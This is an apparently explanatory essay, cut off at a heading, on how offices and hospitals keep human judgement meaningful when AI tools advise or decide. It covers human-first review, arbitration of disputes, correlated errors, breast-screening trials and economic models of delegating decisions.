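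The chatbot alone scored close to 90 per cent. When an AI is that much better than the people it advises, anything that weakens its influence on all their decisions will probably reduce accuracy. Having people decide first is more useful where they are as good as the AI or can tell when it is wrong. The doctors seemed able to use the chatbot's advice selectively. After seeing it, they improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

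Human-first cases took 57 seconds longer on average, a difference that could be due to chance. But six doctors in that group didn't always follow the procedure, and some pasted in the case without their own answers. Excluding those six, the difference was 92 seconds on cases that otherwise took about ten and a half minutes. At that rate, someone who handles 20 such cases a day would need about half an hour more.

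### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In these experiments the AI was right most of the time. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) tested what happens when an AI breaks down. The figures below come from a short commentary by Neely (2026), *A human in the loop is not a control*, and are provisional until someone checks them against the paper.

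The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds. They then cut its reliability in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. Only six mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly.

One group of physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer. Neely reports that this did not improve their performance. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong and physicians could be right only by disagreeing with it, this group was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the group who saw the AI's answer first.

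The gap is large, but Neely gives no margin of error. The two scores average about 58 per cent, which suggests the groups were roughly equal in size. If each had 24 physicians, and individual scores typically varied by 20 percentage points, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 25 points. If they varied by 25 points, the range would include zero. So the result is decent evidence that having physicians decide first gave no large protection here, but weak evidence that it did harm.

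Neely's account doesn't include the researchers' explanation for the gap. In the last block, the researchers deliberately mismatched what physicians heard and what they saw, so a physician who relied on a misleading picture could have been wrong before the AI's answer appeared. Another possibility is that the human-first physicians listened carefully for their first answer and then accepted the AI's correction without listening again, while those who saw the AI's answer at the start could check it against the sound.

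The answers people gave before seeing the AI's could help separate these explanations. If the human-first group was right only about 52 per cent of the time at that stage, the AI did little to mislead them overall, and they needed better evidence. If they were right 70 per cent of the time and then switched, they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI's, and they needed a reason to trust their own judgement.

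Neely also points out that this was a laboratory task testing one skill, that 38 per cent of the physicians were still in training, and that AI systems rarely fail so abruptly in practice. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another disappointing result. In an experiment with 373 people on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, three forcing steps failed to reduce the AI's biasing effect. The steps were least effective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

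### When the first judgement gives little protection

A first judgement is independent only if the AI hasn't influenced what the person sees. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German radiologists whose worklist showed which scans the AI had tagged as normal before they opened any of them. Some read all the "normal" scans in the AI-supported software and then switched to another program for the rest. If they had recorded a first judgement, they would already have known part of the AI's answer. Hiding the tag might not be enough where the AI also sorts the queue, as the blood-clot tool did, because a scan's place in the queue reveals the AI's answer.

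Even with an untouched file, the first judgement can become a formality. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies that found people generally prefer to avoid mental effort. An officer who knows that a good answer will appear as soon as she enters something has little reason to spend ten minutes on her own. She may click "allow" every time and then copy the AI. An office could counter this by withholding the AI's answer on one claim in 20, chosen at random, without telling her which. Her first answer would then sometimes be final, so a careless entry could hurt a claimant. A colleague should check those claims before the decisions go out.

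Time pressure can reverse the benefit of starting without AI. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. People had either 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. Those who began without the chatbot wrote better essays than those who had it from the start when they had 30 minutes, but worse ones when they had 10. Extra time helped the people who began without it a great deal and the others very little.

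Unlike in the human-first procedure, nobody in this task had to record an answer before using the chatbot. Still, the result suggests that an office should not add a first judgement to a job that already allows too little time. Most of the Polish counsellors' interviews lasted four minutes or less, so counsellors asked for a first judgement would probably have typed something just to get to the next screen. An office that doesn't have the extra time for every claim could follow the procedure properly on a random share of them.

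Finally, a person may be unable to recognise the AI's error even after thinking about the case, like the officer who didn't know the rule on fluctuating conditions.

Some people would get the answer right alone but are misled by the AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers correctly rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Having the inexperienced readers decide first would have recorded their correct answers, but they might still have changed them after seeing the AI's marks.

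### What auditors can learn from first answers

Asking officers to decide first may do little to protect their judgement, but their first answers are still useful to an auditor because an office can use them to calculate its switch fraction directly.

Unlike a control sample, the confidence ratings can help an auditor tell whether an officer is weighing the AI's advice or copying it. If she often switches to the AI's answer when she was 55 per cent sure of her own but seldom does when she was 95 per cent sure, she is probably weighing the advice. If she switches equally often in both cases, she may be copying it. The auditor can also read her reasons. Unlike "agree with AI", a reason such as "The AI found the hospital letter on page 12" is evidence that she looked at the file again.

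Suppose an office decides 1,000 yes-or-no claims each quarter, and its AI is right on 950 of them.

| | First quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 900 | 780 |
| First answers that differed from the AI's | 130 | 230 |
| Of those, claims that ended as the AI proposed | 85 | 220 |
| Switch fraction | 65% | 96% |
| Final decisions that were correct | 965 | 950 |

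A manager who looked only at final decisions would see accuracy slip from 96.5 to 95 per cent over the year and might not worry. But the accuracy of officers' first answers, given before they see the AI's answer, has fallen by 12 percentage points, and they now adopt the AI's answer almost every time they differ from it. Officers improved on the AI's accuracy at the start of the year but no longer do.

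The table can't show whether the officers have lost skill or just stopped trying at the first step. To find out, the office could give them some claims and tell them beforehand that no AI answer will follow. If their accuracy returns to 90 per cent, they had stopped trying. If it stays at 78 per cent, they have lost skill and need training.

Comparing officers' first answers with the AI's can also reveal that the AI is failing, even when no individual officer has noticed. Suppose officers working alone are right on 80 per cent of yes-or-no claims, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. While the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, their first answers will differ from its answers on about 26 claims in every 100. If its accuracy drops to 50 per cent, they will differ on about 50. A hundred claims would be enough to reveal the change, even if every officer then switched to the AI's answer.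 Most of the physicians in the heart-sound study didn't report that their AI was failing, but someone comparing all their first answers with its output might have noticed, provided the physicians had sound evidence to judge from.

This alarm works only while officers give honest first answers. If managers appraise officers on how often their first answer matches the final decision, officers will learn to enter whatever they expect the AI to recommend. Disagreements would become rare, and the office would lose its record of what its staff think. The auditor should therefore be able to see each officer's first answers, but line managers should see only team totals.

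## Separate human and AI judgements with a third party to settle disputes

Under a human-first procedure, the officer settles her own disagreement with the AI, and at that point she may give up a correct answer. An office can instead pass disputed claims to someone else:

1. The officer decides the claim from the claimant's own documents.
2. The AI decides the same claim. Neither has access to the other's answer.
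3. If the two answers match, the decision goes out.
4. If they differ, an arbiter who has not worked on the claim reads the file and decides.

On a yes-or-no claim, the AI's answer now takes effect only if the officer independently reaches the same answer or the arbiter chooses it after reading the file. This makes it harder for decisions to pass to the AI unnoticed, as long as the arbiter actually reads the file. The AI still influences which of the officer's decisions get a second look, because nobody reviews those it agrees with.

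### Why independence matters

The procedure can't catch a mistake that the officer and the AI both make. Suppose the officer is wrong on 10 per cent of yes-or-no claims and the AI on 8 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.8 per cent of claims. If they tend to go wrong on the same claims, the figure is higher:

both wrong = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here a and b are the two error rates, and r is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and rises as they coincide more often. If r is 0.5, both are wrong on about 4.9 per cent of claims.

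| Per 10,000 claims | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,280 | 8,687 |
| They disagree, so the arbiter decides | 1,640 | 826 |
| Both wrong, so the error goes out | 80 | 487 |
| All errors, if the arbiter is right on 90% of disputes | 244 | 570 |

In both columns the office makes fewer errors than the officer alone (1,000) or the AI alone (800). Six times as many errors go unnoticed in the second column as in the first, but a manager could easily misread the second as better because the arbiter has half as much work and the officer and the AI agree on 92 per cent of claims instead of 84.

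Keeping the two answers hidden stops one judge from influencing the other, but that is only one cause of shared errors. (Not everyone does even this. Two people read each British breast scan, and the second may or may not know what the first decided, according to Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*.) Both judges will still go wrong if the file they read is missing a hospital letter. An AI trained on the office's past decisions may have picked up its officers' bad habits, and some claims are difficult for everybody.

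### Mistaking agreement for confirmation

When two judges agree, the second opinion adds less evidence if both relied on the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls ignoring this overlap "correlation neglect" and gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If only one of them has given an opinion, and it is positive, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5 per cent. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83 per cent. But if the AI merely repeats what the doctor saw in the same X-ray, the chance is still 6.5 per cent, so a hospital that assumed independence would treat many healthy people.

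Most real cases are somewhere in between. Amin and colleagues measure the overlap, λ, as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. They then work out how far off a person's estimate will be if she ignores the overlap:

average squared error = 1/T + 2λτ/T²

T is the total precision of her starting knowledge, her own evidence and the AI's evidence, and τ is the precision of the AI's evidence alone. Precision is one divided by the variance. Suppose her starting knowledge and her own evidence each have a precision of 1, the AI's evidence has a precision of 0.5, and she already has 80 per cent of the AI's information. Without the AI, her average squared error would be 0.5. After hearing from the AI, she believes it has fallen to 0.4, but it has risen to about 0.53 because she has counted most of the AI's evidence twice.

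In this model, an AI always helps a person if less than half of its information overlaps with hers. Above that, a weak AI makes her judgements worse, and only a sufficiently strong one helps. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't measure the overlap in any real office. It also describes a person who combines the AI's answer with her own, whereas arbitration treats agreement between the two as confirmation. But the same danger arises if the office tells claimants that two independent judges have confirmed a decision.

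To find out how often both judges are wrong, an office has to check some of the claims on which they agree. In the table, about 1 per cent of agreed decisions are wrong if errors are unrelated and 5 per cent if the correlation is 0.5, so a random sample of 300 would contain about 3 errors in the first case and 16 in the second. The person who checks these claims needs evidence that the officer and the AI lacked, perhaps from a phone call to the claimant, because she may make the same mistake if she only rereads the file.

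### Four medical experiments

*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared separation with other arrangements in four medical settings. Fourteen radiologists looked for abnormalities in 240 knee MRI scans, 44 medical professionals classified 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), 16 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 18 X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees assessed up to 90 short endoscopy videos of the bowel.

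The researchers call their version of separation "displacement", because the AI still has a role but nobody deals with it directly. They simulated it using the answers participants gave before seeing the AI's advice. A computer picked a participant and a case at random, and compared the participant's first answer with the AI's. If they matched, that answer was final. If not, the computer picked a second participant and used their first answer to the same case as the final one.

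| Share of correct answers | Knee MRI | ECG | Spinal X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Concurrent advice | 84% | 82% | – | – |
| Human-first | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displacement | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

Displacement scored highest in three of the four settings, although its lead over human-first was negligible for X-rays. The X-ray and endoscopy studies didn't include concurrent advice, so we don't know whether displacement would have scored higher than concurrent advice there.

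The researchers report that displacement was significantly better than every alternative for MRI and endoscopy. But they calculated its margin of error from the number of simulated draws, which they could increase without collecting more data. The real uncertainty depends on the number of participants and cases, and the MRI study had only 14 radiologists.

ECG reading was different because the people were much less accurate than the AI. When a participant disagreed with the AI under displacement, the case went to another participant, who was typically right only about half the time and so often overruled the AI's better answer. Participants who saw the AI's answer from the start could adopt it, and they scored 12 percentage points more than the AI alone. Cabitza and colleagues note that the ECG study had more participants with relatively little expertise. They also assigned concurrent advice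 and human-first to different people, and those given concurrent advice never answered alone, so we can't check whether that group happened to be better readers.

If the AI is much better at the task than the officer, an office gains little by sending disputes between them to an arbiter who is no better than the officer, so the choice of arbiter matters a great deal.

### Was it separation or the extra person?

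Displacement brings a second person into every disputed case, while the other arrangements use one person throughout. On a yes-or-no question it amounts to a majority vote between two people and the AI. If h is a person's accuracy, A is the AI's, and all their errors are unrelated, the vote is right with probability:

hA + (1 − h)Ah + h(1 − A)h

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disputes in which the second person sides with whichever is right. For the knee scans, the terms add up to 0.608 + 0.146 + 0.116 = 0.87, which matches the simulation result.

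Cabitza and colleagues didn't test a group of people without AI, but we can estimate how one would have done. Three people with unrelated errors, voting by majority, would score roughly 85 per cent on the knee scans, 89 per cent on the X-rays and 86 per cent on the endoscopy videos. Those scores are very close to displacement's 87, 89 and 85. So the gain may come mostly from combining three judgements, whether people or AI make them. In practice, three people would probably do somewhat worse, since doctors tend to find the same scans difficult.

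The AI does save work. Displacement needed about 1.3 human judgements per knee scan, whereas two people with a third to settle their disputes would need about 2.4.

To measure the effect of separation itself, researchers would have to use the same number of people in every arrangement. They could compare two readers who both see the AI's answer with two who don't, and have the same arbiter settle disputes in each group.

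The simulation may also overstate how well displacement works, because the AIs in the MRI and ECG studies were simulated too, and the researchers set their accuracy. The published figures imply that a radiologist and the AI were both wrong on about 6 per cent of knee scans, not much more than the 4.8 per cent expected if their errors were unrelated. A real AI might share more of the radiologists' mistakes. In the endoscopy study, people and the AI agreed on 74 per cent of cases, compared with at most 68 per cent if their errors had been unrelated. Displacement scored a few points below the score calculated from the formula in that study.

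However, participants gave their first answers knowing that the AI's advice would follow. They might have been more careful if those answers could have been final.

### Breast screening with an AI as an independent reader

Breast screening is a better test of what an AI adds, because Swedish hospitals already have two radiologists read every scan separately. An AI can replace one of them, so the number of readers stays the same.

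*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which two radiologists and an AI read the scans of 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital without access to each other's readings. If any of them flagged a scan, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The researchers could then work out what would have happened with different sets of first readers.

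| First readers | Scans flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist and the AI found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists, with a plausible range from no difference to 9 per cent more. They also flagged 21 per cent more scans, but so many of these were dismissed at the discussion stage that slightly fewer women had to come back.

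The rule here is stricter than simple arbitration. The radiologists discuss a scan unless every reader judges it normal, so they discuss it even if every reader flags it. This suits the task because missing a cancer does far more harm than having an unnecessary discussion.

The table shows that the AI and the radiologists missed different cancers. The AI found 19 that both radiologists had missed, and the radiologists found 23 that the AI had missed. But the trial can't show how many cancers they all missed, because women with three normal readings had no further tests. The researchers planned a follow-up to look for cancers that appeared later.

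### Do arbiters defer to the AI?

In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI flagged 1,898 scans that both radiologists had passed as normal, and discussion led to a recall in only 87 of these cases, or 4.6 per cent. The recall rate was 14.2 per cent for scans flagged by one radiologist and 57.2 per cent for those flagged by two, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*.

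The radiologists in these discussions could see the AI's score and the area it had marked. They also knew that two colleagues had found nothing, which Dembrower and colleagues think made them more likely to dismiss the AI's flag. In ordinary use, only one colleague would have cleared the scan, so radiologists might take the AI's flags more seriously.

It is harder to say whether the radiologists dismissed too many of the AI's flags. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) reports that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged the scan than if a radiologist had. That might mean the radiologists were too sceptical of the AI, but we would expect the same result if they recalled only the most suspicious of its flags. To settle this, researchers would need to know how many of the women whose flags were dismissed later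 developed cancer where the AI had marked.

Arbiters in the GEMINI study also often overruled the AI. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), the AI sent 1,345 additional scans to senior readers, who recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. The readers dismissed more than half of the additional scans after looking at the women's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use. These readers had their own evidence, like the pilots who could check a faulty compass against other instruments.

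All these arbiters were specialists, and they saw the AI raise many false alarms for every cancer it found, which gave them good practice in doubting it. An arbiter in a benefits office might find that the AI's alarms are usually right, and so get less of that practice.

Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 8 to 0.5 per cent, while the officer is still wrong on 10 per cent of claims and their errors are unrelated. Of every 10,000 claims, the arbiter now gets 1,040, and the AI is right on 995 of them. If she is right on 90 per cent of disputes, she makes 104 mistakes. The officer and the AI are both wrong on another 5 claims, which brings the total to 109 errors, more than twice the 50 the AI would make alone. To match the AI, she would have to be right on almost 96 per cent of disputes.

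The arbiter could reach that figure by siding with the AI every time, and after a few months she may well start to. Every decision would then match the AI's answer, as it already does when the officer and the AI agree. The office would be paying an officer to read each file and an arbiter to settle disputes, though neither would affect the result.

An office can make this less likely by having the arbiter record her own finding before she sees either answer. It can then show her both answers without revealing which is the AI's, although the wording may give it away. Hiding the source also hides some useful information, since an arbiter who knows that the AI can't read handwriting has good reason to doubt its answer about a handwritten letter. The office could instead tell her what evidence each answer rests on. Deliberately planted errors would help to show whether she is still reading the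 files.

### What arbitration costs

Whether this arrangement saves money depends on how many people judged each case before AI was introduced. In breast screening, replacing one of the two radiologists with AI halves the number of first readings done by people. Dembrower and colleagues calculate that for every 100,000 women screened, a hospital's radiologists would do 100,000 fewer readings and hold 1,562 more discussions.

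Two linked British studies examined the same replacement using past scans. In the first, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), 22 readers arbitrated the disputed cases as they normally would. Replacing the second reader with the AI was about as accurate as keeping two people, within a margin of 5 per cent, and the arbiters corrected many of the AI's false alarms.

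Its companion, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, estimates the workload:

| | Two people | One person and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| First readings by people | 249,916 | 133,943 |
| Arbitration readings | 7,740 | 12,408 |
| Total, in units of one first reading | 288,616 | 195,983 |

If each arbitration reading takes as long as five first readings, staff spend 32 per cent less time overall. The saving would disappear only if an arbitration reading took as long as about 25 first readings. However, the extra arbitration falls on senior radiologists, who are the hardest staff to replace. Some screening services let radiographers do first readings but not arbitration, so a service could have spare radiographers while the queue for its senior radiologists grows.

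A benefits office usually starts with one officer per claim. If she still reads every file in full, the AI saves her no time and the arbiter is an added cost. With the original error rates of 10 and 8 per cent, the office would need an arbiter for about one claim in six. The arrangement might still be worthwhile, because errors reaching claimants would fall from 1,000 to 244 in every 10,000 claims. But an office that bought the AI to clear a backlog will be tempted to let its officers skim the files, and if their judgements become careless, it is no longer worth having both theirs and the AI's.

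### An AI that routes scans and marks findings

Hospitals can save a similar amount of work without keeping the judgements apart. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, groups the designs by whether the AI acts as an independent second reader, decides how many people read a scan, or marks the image for the people reading it. Sweden's MASAI trial combined the last two. Its AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas, which gave the radiologists concurrent advice.

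*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists. They counted "interval cancers", which were not detected at screening but were diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

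| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers, but the plausible range runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better. Earlier results from the trial, summarised in ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), showed 44 per cent less reading work and 29 per cent more cancers found at screening.

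The rise in the share of cancers found at screening also needs careful interpretation. Based on the rates, radiologists in the AI group found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the remaining extra cancers would presumably have appeared more than two years later, and finding them early may have helped. But some may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

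MASAI is stronger evidence about women's health than ScreenTrustCAD, because it assigned women at random and followed them after screening. But it is much weaker evidence about whether the radiologists or the AI were deciding, because the radiologists saw the AI's marks as they read, and their reports don't show what they would have concluded without them. In ScreenTrustCAD, the hospital had each reader's separate answer for almost every woman, so it could see which cancers depended on the AI. Neither trial compared the two designs, so we can't say which finds more cancers for the same amount of work.

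A hospital that routinely marks scans could use a control sample of unmarked ones to find out what its radiologists would conclude alone.

### When there is no time for an arbiter

Radiologists can discuss a disputed scan the next day, but on the night of 1 July 2002, the crews of two aircraft above Überlingen in southern Germany had less than a minute to avoid a collision. A Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were flying at the same height on crossing paths. A controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's automatic collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, while the linked system on the Boeing issued an instruction to descend.

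The Boeing's crew obeyed the automatic system, but the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, who repeated his instruction because he didn't know about the automatic one. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller and the automatic system judged the situation separately, and the aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed the system. Either one alone could probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed the system, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed below it.

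German investigators found that the international rules on these systems were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization then stated explicitly that pilots must follow the automatic system's instruction even if a controller gives a different one, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports that it is following such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew says the conflict is over.

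This rule delegates authority over people to a machine, but it does so openly, for a few seconds at a time, and everyone involved knows about it in advance. The automatic system doesn't have to be right every time for the rule to work, because much of the benefit comes from both crews following the same source.

Offices need a rule for what happens while a dispute waits. Suppose an AI recommends stopping a woman's benefit, the officer wants to continue it, and the arbiter has a six-week backlog. If the software stops the payment in the meantime, the AI's decision stands for those six weeks, even if the arbiter later finds in her favour. A longer backlog therefore gives the AI more power, even though nobody has changed the formal procedure. The office could instead keep paying until the arbiter rules. It would sometimes pay people who weren't entitled, but it could try to recover that money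 later. If it wrongly stopped a payment and the person was evicted, paying her the missed money later wouldn't reverse the eviction.

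## Dividing cases between people and AI

Instead of paying for an arbiter, an office could let the AI decide some claims alone and have officers decide the rest. The office then openly delegates authority over the AI's share. It still has to choose which claims to hand over, and the division can later shift without anyone noticing.

### Why let someone with different aims decide?

A manager can ask a better-informed expert for advice and decide herself, or she can let him decide. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that she does better to let him decide, as long as the difference between their aims isn't too large compared with her own uncertainty.

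Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, works through a simple version. Suppose the right grant for adapting a disabled person's home is equally likely to be any amount from £1,000 to £2,000. An assessor who has visited the home knows the right amount, and the manager doesn't. He would always like to give £100 more than that. The loss to the manager is the square of the error, so an award that is £200 out is four times as bad as one that is £100 out. (Economists call this the uniform-quadratic case.)

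If she delegates, every award is £100 too high. Measured in thousands of pounds, her loss is 0.1² = 0.01.

If she asks for advice, she can't take his figure at face value, because he will add £100. If she subtracts £100, he will add £200. The only advice she can believe is vague. With these figures, the most he can credibly tell her is whether the right amount is below or above £1,300, and she then pays the middle of that range, £1,150 or £1,650. He has no reason to lie. When the right amount is exactly £1,300 he would like to pay £1,400, which is £250 away from both. Her awards are now correct on average but often a long way out:

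average loss = (0.3³ + 0.7³) / 12 ≈ 0.031

That is three times the loss from delegating. In this version, delegating is better than taking advice whenever the advice has any value. Once the assessor's bias reaches £250, she can't believe any message from him, but letting him decide is still better than paying everyone £1,500 if his bias is below about £289.

The manager can do slightly better by limiting what the expert may choose. The best limit is a cap of £1,900, which lowers the loss from 0.01 to about 0.0087. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the manager worse off unless the conflict of aims is extreme. One likely reason is that an expert who expects a veto proposes whatever the manager will accept, so some of his knowledge is lost.

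### When the expert is an AI

These results assume that the expert knows the right answer, that the manager has no information of her own, and that she knows the size and direction of his bias. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026) point out in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* that asking for advice may be better than delegating if any of these assumptions is false.

An office often doesn't know an AI's bias. Suppose a tool awards £400 too much to half of applicants and £200 too little to the other half. Its average award is £100 too high, the same as the assessor's. But its average loss is (0.4² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.10, which is ten times the loss from delegating to him and more than the loss from paying everyone £1,500 (0.083). A manager who checked only the average would see nothing unusual. She also couldn't choose a sensible cap, because the best cap depends on the bias,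 and a software update could suddenly change the bias.

But if an AI's error is constant and known, the office may not need to delegate. When the assessor learns that his manager subtracts £100 from his figures, he adds more to them. A tool that is always £100 too high won't adjust its figures in response, so the manager can subtract £100 and pay the right amount.

A vendor who profits from larger awards might react, though, by adjusting its tool. Its incentive would be similar to that of the financial advisers Ottaviani was writing about, who earn commission. In his model, an adviser may not know which people see through his advice and which follow it literally. If half are of each kind, an adviser with a £100 bias inflates his figures by £200. The first group subtract £200 and pay the right amount, and the second group pay £200 too much. Officers who copy a tool's output would be in the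 second group.

Advice from people may also be more honest than the theory predicts. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof ran a laboratory experiment in which managers and better-informed workers agreed about the best project in three situations and disagreed in a fourth. Workers almost always told the truth except when their interests conflicted with the managers'. Managers who delegated allowed workers fewer options when a conflict was more likely. But many managers kept the decision and relied on advice, and how often they did so was not clearly related to the likelihood of conflict.

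### Keeping people's effort up

In Dessein's model, the expert already knows the answer, but an officer has to work to find it. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to study who should be in charge when the officer's effort depends on that choice. The officer and the AI both look for the best option, and whoever is in charge accepts the other's proposal only if their own search finds nothing. If the AI is in charge, the officer's work matters only when the AI finds nothing, so she puts in less effort.

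Suppose the AI picks the organisation's favourite option, which is worth 1 to the organisation and 0.5 to the officer. The officer picks her own favourite, which is worth 0.9 to the organisation and 1 to her. Finding the options with probability e takes effort that lowers her payoff by e²/2. If the AI finds them with probability E, she raises e to 1 − 0.5E when she is in charge, but only to 1 − E when the AI is.

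| AI's chance of success | Officer's chance when she is in charge | Value to the organisation | Officer's chance when the AI is in charge | Value to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 0.83 | 30% | 0.78 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.86 | 20% | 0.84 |
| 90% | 55% | 0.90 | 10% | 0.91 |

In the first row, the AI is more likely than the officer to succeed and makes choices the organisation prefers. The organisation still does better with the officer in charge, but only because she would put in less effort under the AI. If she worked just as hard, putting the AI in charge would be worth 0.88. The AI should take over only when its chance of success is above 87.5 per cent.

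By the same reasoning, an organisation might prefer a less reliable AI, or even one whose choices its staff dislike (which Athey and colleagues call "antagonistic AI"), because staff would work harder to avoid relying on it. An office could more sensibly inspect or reward its officers' work, but the model leaves out these options. My assumption about how burdensome effort is also makes the example more favourable to the officer than real life, since without an AI she would always find the best option. The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much less effort people actually make.

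Athey and colleagues let authority depend on facts that everyone can observe, such as the type of claim. With the figures above, the AI would decide the types on which it succeeds more than 87.5 per cent of the time, and officers would decide the rest.

### A rule for choosing which claims to automate

An office can divide claims between people and AI according to the AI's confidence in its assessment of each one. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) sets out a rule for yes-or-no decisions. The rule requires the AI's probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that about 70 of every 100 claims given a 70 per cent chance of being valid are valid.

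Let x be the AI's probability that a claim is valid. If the AI decides alone, it allows the claim when x is above a half and refuses it when x is below a half, so it is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). V(x) is the probability that an officer decides correctly after seeing x. To get the most decisions right, the office should automate a claim when:

max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

In an invented example, the AI gives some claims a 95 per cent chance of being valid, and officers who see this estimate are right 93 per cent of the time, so V(0.95) = 0.93. Automating these claims gets two more right in every 100. When the AI's estimate is only 65 per cent, officers are right 74 per cent of the time, so leaving those claims to them gets nine more right in every 100.

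An officer can always follow the AI, so if she weighed all the evidence correctly, she would never do worse than it, and automation would not make the office more accurate. V(x) falls below the AI's accuracy only because people overrule the AI too often. The rule ignores the time that automation saves and counts every error equally. If wrongly refusing a claim does more harm than wrongly paying one, the office should instead compare the expected harm from each kind of error.

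### Testing the rule on fact-checkers

Agarwal and colleagues measured V(x) in 2024 by paying 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each person judged 30 statements and saw a probability from GPT-4o, a leading AI model at the time, which had no internet access. Participants could search the web, and they learned the right answer after each judgement.

People did worse than the AI alone when it rated a statement less than 33 per cent or more than 69 per cent likely to be true, and better when its rating was in between. When it rated a statement 50 per cent likely to be true, people were right 62 per cent of the time.

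The researchers then tested several arrangements on a new group of people.

| Arrangement | Correct | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
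| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI was more accurate than giving them all to either, and it took less than half as much human time as having people decide them all. The best possible combination of people's answers and the AI's probabilities would have scored about 75.3 per cent, so the division lost very little accuracy.

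The last two rows matter most for keeping authority with people. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements they still decided raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. An office with similar results could hide the AI's answer on the claims its officers decide and lose almost no accuracy, and the officers would have no answer to copy. When people had to decide every statement, however, seeing the AI's probability raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, so an office that can't automate would lose more accuracy by hiding it.

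### Why people used the AI too little

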